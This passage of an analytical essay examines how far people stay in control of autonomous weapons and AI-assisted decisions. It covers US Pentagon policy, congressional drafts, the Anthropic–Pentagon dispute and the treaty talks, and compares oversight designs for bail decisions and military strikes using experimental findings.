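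What the directive adds is a senior review. Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest military officer. Before the armed forces may use it, the under secretary for acquisition takes the research official's place and the three decide again. They have to verify, among other things, that:

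- the weapon finishes its attacks within the time and area its users intended, and otherwise stops or asks an operator
- tests have shown that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgment over it
- engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour
- lawyers have reviewed it

A substantially different algorithm, mission, environment or type of target requires a new review.

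Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected
- supervised weapons that protect bases or crewed vehicles from sudden or massed attacks by firing at equipment
- supervised weapons that protect unmanned vehicles and vessels by firing at equipment
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment

The automatic guns that defend warships against missiles fit the exemption for crewed vehicles. A gun that automatically fired at people approaching a base would not, because the exemption covers only weapons that target equipment.

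The line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons depends on how specifically the operator chooses the target. An operator who picks a particular formation of enemy tanks has selected the target, but one who tells the weapon to attack any tank of a certain model has not. Some homing missiles find their target only after launch. The directive counts these as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that only the chosen targets will be within the sensor's view when it switches on. Whether such a missile needs a senior review may therefore depend on how its users intend to fire it.

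The review has an advantage over the rushed approval of individual targets because the officials have time and test results. But they know nothing about the place where the weapon will be used. They also don't have to insist on the lowest possible risk, because the directive requires only that the chance of unintended attacks be "acceptable" while the weapon still does its job, and it gives no number. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

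The directive also covers only weapon systems, so it appears to exclude separate decision-support systems such as Maven, which include much of the most important software today. An officer who uses such a system and has one minute to approve each target may be exercising too little judgment by any standard, but the senior review would not catch this.

The public knows little about how the review has worked, because senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons. But according to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must report to Congress every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, notify Congress of any waiver, and explain any change to the directive within 30 days.

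### The revision and the Senate's rules

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise the directive. The deadline passed in early September, and no revised version appears to have become public by early December.

Some Democrats fear that the revision will weaken human control. Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that taking people out of these decisions makes killing easier, which makes it easier to go to war. Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 update, is less worried because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons. If they do, there is good reason to expect them to reject a drone that crashes or attacks its own side. This is less reassuring about civilians, since a weapon can reliably destroy enemy vehicles and still kill too many people nearby. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan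 (2026) argues for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them.

A policy that the Pentagon can rewrite by itself is a weak guarantee, and the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed to put much of it into law. Its draft of the annual defence bill, finished in June, largely follows a proposal by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the Republican majority accepted. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require:

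- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or end an attack
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- adequate monitoring data for the people in charge
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target
- a central register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses

The draft would also forbid using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", extending the directive's phrase to decision-support systems. This matters more for present wars than the draft's additions on autonomous weapons. But the draft would not specify how much time or information a planner needs. A record of why software chose a building could help investigators after a strike like the one in Minab, but only if it showed how old the information was.

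Read literally, a requirement for supervision and a way to intervene could rule out weapons that fly without a radio link, though the Pentagon might argue that an automatic shut-off is enough. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the committee was not trying to discourage such weapons. The draft would also rely on the Pentagon's independent testing office, which would struggle to test more weapons more thoroughly if its budget were cut by two-thirds, as the Pentagon had proposed.

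The House of Representatives passed a defence bill on 22 July while the Senate's version was stalled, MeriTalk reported. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text, but its announcement did not mention the rules on human judgment. The House published a version the same day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the two chambers still had differences to resolve. The House text, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), includes autonomy requirements for unmanned ships and standards for autonomous defences against small drones. Until a final bill becomes law, the committee's rules do not bind the Pentagon.

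### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Meanwhile, the Pentagon is creating an organisation to acquire such weapons faster. In September 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon plans to propose a commander by 7 January 2027 and begin initial operations by 1 October.

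A new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress. The Senate Armed Services Committee included permission for one in its draft, but according to the memo that Vincent obtained, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the start-up money is also uncertain, because it is supposed to come from a separate spending bill that may not pass.

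The command would not by itself reduce human involvement, since people steer many drones remotely. But its approved mission is to build unmanned forces quickly and cheaply, and thousands of drones need either more autonomy or thousands of pilots. The officials conducting the senior review would then have to resist pressure from a four-star commander whose success depends on speed.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

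A supplier can also try to limit how a military uses its software. Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a public statement on 26 February that current models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He did not object to partly autonomous weapons, and he thought fully autonomous ones might eventually be important for national defence. Unlike an objection based on dignity, his could therefore disappear as models improve.

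Pentagon officials answered that they had no interest in weapons without human involvement, that existing law and policy were enough, and that a private company should not have a veto over military operations. The last point has merit, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company, and an army needs to know that its tools will work during a war. But a company that thinks its product is unsafe for a particular use is normally free to refuse to sell it for that use, and the buyer can find another supplier.

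The promise to obey law and policy is a weak limit on autonomous weapons, because no American law bans them and the directive permits them after a review that the Pentagon can waive. "Any lawful purpose" could therefore include the use Anthropic wanted to exclude. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within days. The agreement barred using OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. But the directive requires human judgment rather than control, and that judgment may end before the weapon chooses its target.

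On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March. Later that month, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Neither ruling addressed whether Claude could safely control a weapon.

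### The treaty talks

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, the United States, Russia and others blocked the start of formal negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Jurist, a legal news service. Instead, a group of government experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

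The United States prefers voluntary standards. It has argued since 2018 that automatic targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce civilian deaths, so a ban could lead to more deaths. In 2023 it launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which 58 states had endorsed by late 2024. Russia argues that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons and that negotiators must consider states' defence interests.

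Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the group seeking a binding agreement. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating one. Most governments at the conference thought the existing laws were not designed for automated targeting. The radar example partly supports this view, because the law requires careful judgment but does not specify how long before a strike a person may make that judgment.

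The Red Cross regretted the outcome. Since 2021 it has wanted to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand and predict, and those that target people. It would restrict the rest by limiting their targets, where and how long they operate, and how many attacks they make. They could operate only where there are no civilians and where a person can supervise them and step in.

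The proposed ban on targeting people is clearer than a demand for meaningful human control because it depends on what the weapon attacks, not on how carefully someone considered the attack. Enforcing it would still be hard. A drone that recognises lorries may need only a software update to recognise people, and an inspector who examined it before the update would find no violation.

The states that want a treaty could also leave the consensus process and write a stricter one. Governments did this for anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states later left the landmine treaty because they feared Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the major military powers might still discourage manufacturers and smaller armies, but it would not bind the countries most able to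 build these weapons in large numbers.

### One drone under both standards

The Red Cross and many states call for "meaningful human control", while the standard in American policy is "appropriate human judgment". Suppose an army wants to destroy mobile missile launchers hidden in a 100-square-kilometre area of farmland. It sends a drone that searches for two hours and attacks the first launcher it recognises. The enemy is jamming radio signals, so nobody can contact the drone after launch.

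Under the directive, the drone is autonomous because the operator has chosen a type of target rather than a particular launcher. It needs senior review, but the Pentagon could approve it. Whether it is under meaningful human control depends on whose view is applied, since DiNapoli gives more weight to limits set before launch and Enemark wants people to be able to step in.

| Must the army do this? | Appropriate judgment, under the directive | Meaningful control, DiNapoli's version | Meaningful control, Enemark's version |
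|---|---|---|---|
| Test the drone and limit its time and area | Yes | Yes | Yes, but this is not enough |
| Have a person choose the particular launcher | No | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Be able to stop the drone after launch | Not always | Not necessarily | Yes |
| **May it use this drone?** | **Yes, if senior officials approve** | **Possibly** | **No** |

DiNapoli's version of "meaningful control" is closer to the directive than to Enemark's version, so replacing "appropriate judgment" with "meaningful control" might change very little. If a treaty used the stricter phrase without specifying whether people must be able to intervene after launch, each government could still decide that for itself.

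Suppose the jamming stops and the drone can send pictures to an operator who must approve each attack. The drone could then meet Enemark's standard, but not if one operator supervises 20 drones and each finds a possible launcher every ten minutes. The operator would have 30 seconds for each picture, which may be too little to tell a launcher from a grain lorry. A rule that required only a radio link and an approval button would not prevent this problem.

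The target makes a bigger difference. If the army reprogrammed the drone to search for armed people, the Red Cross would want it banned, even with strict limits on time and area. The directive would not forbid the weapon, but it would require a new senior review because the type of target had changed.

### Nuclear weapons

Governments agree more readily on nuclear weapons. The Biden administration's *Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use them. The Senate committee's draft would put part of this into American law by banning autonomous systems and AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

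The case for automation is also weaker for nuclear launches than for missile defence, because a country with nuclear-armed submarines hidden at sea can usually retaliate even if it waits. A mistaken launch could kill millions of people and start a war that kills many more.

Yet a ban on automated launch decisions would not cover a false warning like the one Petrov received in 1983. A president with a few minutes to respond to such a warning may formally decide while relying almost entirely on a machine. The 2022 American policy is broader than the Senate's ban because it covers "informing" the decision, which includes the warning. The Senate's text also leaves out the use of AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to ban in a separate bill, according to the Arms Control Association.

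Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control", without limiting this to weapons. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026; "SI" is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI) reports that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

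Putting Bessent's version in writing would have forced the two governments to choose their words, though they still could not have checked it, because neither country lets the other inspect its military software. A person can be "involved" in an attack by launching the drone over the farmland or by examining every target for half an hour.

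## Ways to divide a decision between person and machine

A rule that a person must be "involved" in a decision doesn't specify which part the person decides. A judge could decide before seeing a risk score, check the score afterwards, or only hear appeals. Courts and armies can combine the six arrangements below.

### Judge first, then see the advice

Software usually shows its recommendation first, and a person confirms or changes it. In a commit-first design, the person studies the case and records an answer before seeing the advice, then makes a final decision. This is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

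Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, had trainee teachers in China solve 12 classroom problems with AI advice that was misleading half the time. When the advice was misleading, those who answered before seeing it got 54 percent of their final answers right, compared with 37 percent for those who saw the advice first. When the advice was good, both groups got about 66 percent right, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest drop in accuracy from answering first.

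Experiments on judging defendants are less encouraging. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) gave 150 people in Spain three criminal cases, each with witness statements and an AI's assessment of guilt. In the last case, the assessment was wrong and contradicted the witnesses. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the assessment, 66 percent got it right, compared with 37 percent of those who saw the assessment beforehand. But once the first group had seen the assessment, only 43 percent of them gave the right final answer. Few had adopted the AI's assessment, and most of those who got it wrong had moved to a "medium" probability of guilt.

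Experts may instead give a machine's advice too little weight. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to examine X-rays of dogs. Those who answered before seeing the software's advice took no longer on average, about 190 seconds per image. However, when the software disagreed with them, they changed their answer only 5 percent of the time, even though it was more accurate than they were. But Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found that people in a simulation reversed their own judgments about who was an enemy when a robot disagreed at random. Answering first therefore helps only if people can tell when to change their minds.

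Related designs make people wait for the advice or ask for it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested such designs on a task about reducing the carbohydrates in a meal. When the AI was wrong, people using these designs identified the right ingredient to replace in 27 percent of answers, compared with 8 percent for people who saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately and 49 percent for people without any AI. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment closer to a court's work, in which three designs of this kind did not reduce the bias that AI advice caused in psychiatric judgments of violence risk.

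A better reason to make judges record a decision before seeing the machine's advice may be that the court can compare it with their final decision. The court could then see how often the advice changed a decision and, where the outcome later becomes known, whether the change helped. It could also tell whether a judge who follows the advice 98 percent of the time is deferring to it or would have agreed anyway.

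In a strike, an officer would describe what is in the picture before seeing the software's label. But the officer would know the picture was shown because the software found a target in it. The army could mix in pictures without targets, but if half the pictures had none, each officer would review only half as many flagged pictures in the same time.

### Show advice only where it helps

In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) trained a program to decide when people should see a risk score. A person first estimated how likely a defendant was to break the terms of release. The program then showed the score only if earlier data suggested the score would be more accurate than the person's estimate.

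In an experiment with 1,096 online workers, some received this selective advice, which showed them the score in 37 percent of cases. They predicted better than people who always saw the score after making an estimate, and about as well as the score alone. They wrongly rated 23 percent of the defendants who didn't break the terms as high risk, compared with 38 percent for people who always saw the score. But they missed 51 percent of the defendants who broke the terms, compared with 42 percent.

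If 300 of 1,000 defendants would break the terms, selective advice would produce about 106 fewer false alarms and 29 more misses. Selective advice is therefore better unless a miss is more than about 3.7 times as bad as a false alarm.

Constant advice also made people imitate the score. The score never put anyone's risk at zero, and people who always saw it almost never did either. People without advice predicted zero risk about a tenth of the time, and those predictions were unusually accurate.

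People also respond more strongly to advice they see less often, which is useful only if the program picks the right cases to advise on. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, found that the response depends on how expert people think they are. In an experiment on financial decisions, self-rated experts accepted 53 percent of later advice from an AI that had sometimes withheld it, compared with 38 percent from one that always gave it. Other participants accepted slightly less from the AI that had sometimes withheld advice, though that difference could be due to chance. Judges probably see themselves as experts, so withholding some advice might make them more receptive to the rest.

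Withholding advice may also make people more willing to admit doubt. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people without advice declined to answer about 35 percent of the time. With advice, they declined 1 percent of the time, or 7 percent if accuracy earned them money. The law of war requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but an officer who would have been unsure without advice may fire because the software supplied an answer.

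A court can find out where a machine's advice helps by comparing past decisions with what defendants did after release. It may lose little by withholding the advice elsewhere, since Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that algorithmic recommendations did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate.

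An army could hide the software's label in places where tests show it is often wrong, such as farmland. But tests only cover the conditions testers thought of, and armies rarely learn enough about the people they have killed to find the other errors.

### One-way authority

Under one-way authority, software may release a defendant or call off an attack by itself, but only a person may detain or strike. Kentucky already allows something similar for minor charges. The arrangement makes sense when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, or much harder to correct. Nobody can undo a death, but police can usually rearrest a released defendant, and a commander who holds fire can often strike later.

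If a court considers one violent offence 20 times as bad as one needless detention, releasing a defendant is the better choice when the chance of such an offence is below one in 21, or about 5 percent. Software could release everyone below that line and send the rest to a judge. If the court considered the offence 50 times as bad, the line would fall to about 2 percent. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) applies similar reasoning to data from Dane County and finds that the court could safely classify defendants as lower risk than it does now if a new violent offence is given a low enough weight.

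With one-way authority, targeting software could block a strike instead of only issuing a warning. Before the attack on the school in Minab, officials repeatedly ignored alerts that their intelligence was old. They could not have ignored software that withheld the coordinates until somebody entered a recent image. If such a rule blocked 5 percent of 414 targets a day, and each blocked target took half an hour to clear, the work would take about ten staff hours a day.

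The arrangement fails when release or inaction endangers someone else. A man accused of beating his wife may have a low risk score even though he threatened her that morning, so such charges should go to a judge. On a ship under missile attack, the arrangement has to be reversed, so that the machine is allowed to fire and a person can stop it.

In court, a program that can release defendants but not detain them may still influence who is detained. Suppose it releases 600 of 1,000 defendants and leaves the other 400 to a judge, and 300 of those 400 would also stay out of trouble if released. A judge who knows that the program didn't release these 400 may assume that they are all dangerous. The court could reduce this effect by telling judges that three in four of the defendants they see would stay out of trouble if released.

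### Limits set beforehand

People can also decide in advance what a system may do. Someone specifies the types of target or case, sets numerical limits on the area and duration, and signs for these choices. The system stops when it reaches a limit, and only a named person may extend that limit. Wood argues that a commander who does this can control a weapon that nobody can call back.

If there is a 5 percent chance in any hour that civilians will arrive near a radar on a hillside and stay, a commander who accepts a 2 percent chance that they are there must set the weapon to shut off after about 24 minutes. Recording both percentages makes the commander easier to hold to account, because an investigator can ask why 2 percent was acceptable and where the 5 percent came from.

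A court can limit a risk assessment instrument to certain charges and let any detention based on it lapse after 48 hours unless a judge renews it. The lapse matters most for people without a good lawyer, because they go free if nobody acts.

Support for such limits comes more from argument and experience with older weapons than from experiments. Their main drawback is inflexibility. A missile launcher may leave the permitted area a minute before the weapon finds it, and commanders who lose targets this way will want wider limits. The limits also protect people only if the facts they were based on are still true.

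### Checks on the checker

An institution that relies on reviewers needs to know how many errors they catch. It can measure this by planting cases with known answers, as airports do when they add images of fake weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. An army could add pictures of ordinary lorries labelled as missile launchers and count how many the officers reject, as long as the system discards every planted target before it can reach a weapon.

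A few planted cases are not enough to judge one officer. If an officer catches 10 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 73 percent. With 50 of 100, the range narrows to about 40 to 60 percent. A court can ask judges to review old files with planted errors, since it can't plant a fictional defendant in a hearing.

Many institutions make reviewers explain why they overrule the software. This helps investigators, but it also makes agreeing the easier choice. Agudo and colleagues describe RisCanvi, software used in Catalonia to rate prisoners' risk of reoffending. If an official changes a rating, someone else has to validate the change. Officials disagree with the software 3.2 percent of the time, although only 18 percent of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. The extra step may not be why they disagree so rarely. An institution could still remove the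 imbalance in effort by also requiring reasons for a random sample of agreements.

Auditors need to examine agreements as well, because a person and a machine can make the same mistake. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same man. In one part of the experiment, people saw the software's answer only if it differed from theirs. They got 93.2 percent right, about the same as the software alone. In 1.9 percent of cases, they had made the same mistake as the software, so they got no warning. An audit of disagreements alone would have missed these cases, which made up about two-thirds of all those in which a person ended up agreeing with a wrong answer.

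Agudo and colleagues suggest that a third party should settle disagreements between person and machine. The third party should also review some of the cases where the two agreed, without knowing what either had answered, because otherwise they would never see the cases where both made the same mistake.

None of this helps reviewers who have no time to look. An army can protect their time by making the software stop sending targets when the queue is full. Reviewing 414 targets a day at half an hour each would take 207 hours, or the work of about 26 officers on eight-hour shifts. That is a small number for an armed force that can strike so many targets, so a shortage of reviewers would be largely the force's own choice.

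### A way to challenge the decision

Much of the research on human oversight concerns the professional who uses the software. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that it matters just as much whether the person subject to the decision can understand and question it. A defendant has a strong reason to look for errors and may know facts that nobody else in the courtroom does, such as that he has never been to jail.

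A challenge works as oversight only if the person affected knows about the decision, can see the information behind it, and can quickly reach someone with the power to reverse it. Green found that 12 of 19 policies on fully automated decisions explicitly gave people a right to human intervention afterwards. *Data Justice in Practice* (2022), a guide for developers, extends that right to decisions that AI only informs, which would include those of a judge who relies on a risk score.

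The drawback is that the person harmed by the decision has to challenge it. Suppose software contributes to 40 wrongful detentions. If 30 of the people detained challenge the decision and the reviewer corrects 20 cases, the other 20 people remain in jail. Those who don't challenge it are likely to be people who are ill, don't speak the language or have no lawyer, so a court still needs audits and automatic review dates.

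Courts can safely give machines a larger role than armies can, mainly because people can contest a court's decision in time to limit the harm. A court can free a wrongly detained man after two days, though it can't give him back those days or necessarily the job he lost. An appeal can't help a person killed in a strike, although the victim's family may get an explanation or money and the army may correct its software.

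The difference is between reversible and irreversible decisions, which doesn't always match the division between courts and war. An executed prisoner cannot appeal, just as someone killed in war cannot. A captured fighter can appeal, and if the fighter's status is in doubt, the Geneva Conventions require a tribunal to decide it.

Some people can object before a strike. Hospitals and aid groups give armies their coordinates so that planners can avoid them. Médecins Sans Frontières had done this for its hospital in Kunduz, but an American crew still fired on it in 2015. The laws of war also require attackers to warn civilians when circumstances permit. A warning may give people time to leave, but it doesn't let them show that the target is wrong.

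### One bail case and one strike

The 21-year-old accused of stealing a car has a record that wrongly includes another man's jail sentence, which raises his score to the level at which New Jersey's framework recommends jail. In the strike, software mistakes a lorry carrying irrigation pipes for a rocket launcher, and four farmers are nearby. The table shows what each arrangement could do in these two cases if the judge had five minutes and the officer had two.

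| Arrangement | Bail case | Strike | Does it survive the time pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge first | The judge hears him before seeing the score, but may still believe the false record | The officer describes the lorry before seeing the label | Partly. People can answer quickly, but their first answer may be poor |
| Selective advice | Helps only if the program withholds the score in cases like his | The software hides its label on farmland | Yes, because people set the rule earlier |
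| One-way authority | The software can't jail him, but his false score also stops it from releasing him | The software can block the attack if it detects farmers | Yes, unless waiting would cost lives |
| Limits set beforehand | His detention lapses after 48 hours unless a judge renews it | The commander excludes farmland | Yes |
| Checks on the checker | An audit may find the error, probably too late for him | Earlier tests show whether officers recognise pipes | Tests and audits do. Protected time and second reviewers don't |
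| Contestation | His lawyer proves that the jail sentence belongs to someone else | The farmers don't know that anyone is aiming at them | In court, yes, because it comes afterwards. In the strike, no |

The defendant's most useful protection is the challenge, and the 48-hour limit is a fallback if his lawyer fails to make it. The farmers depend almost entirely on what people did before the lorry appeared. Someone had to test the software on pipes, pass on the result, and either exclude farmland or program the weapon to hold fire.

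If the army itself set the two-minute limit, the commander can allow more time. A lorry parked beside a field will often still be there half an hour later, after a second officer has looked at it and a drone has flown low enough to film the pipes. But if the lorry is a launcher about to fire at a town, waiting could kill more people than the strike would. The commander should therefore decide beforehand what evidence of an imminent launch would justify skipping the second look, because an officer with two minutes left is in a poor position to work that out.
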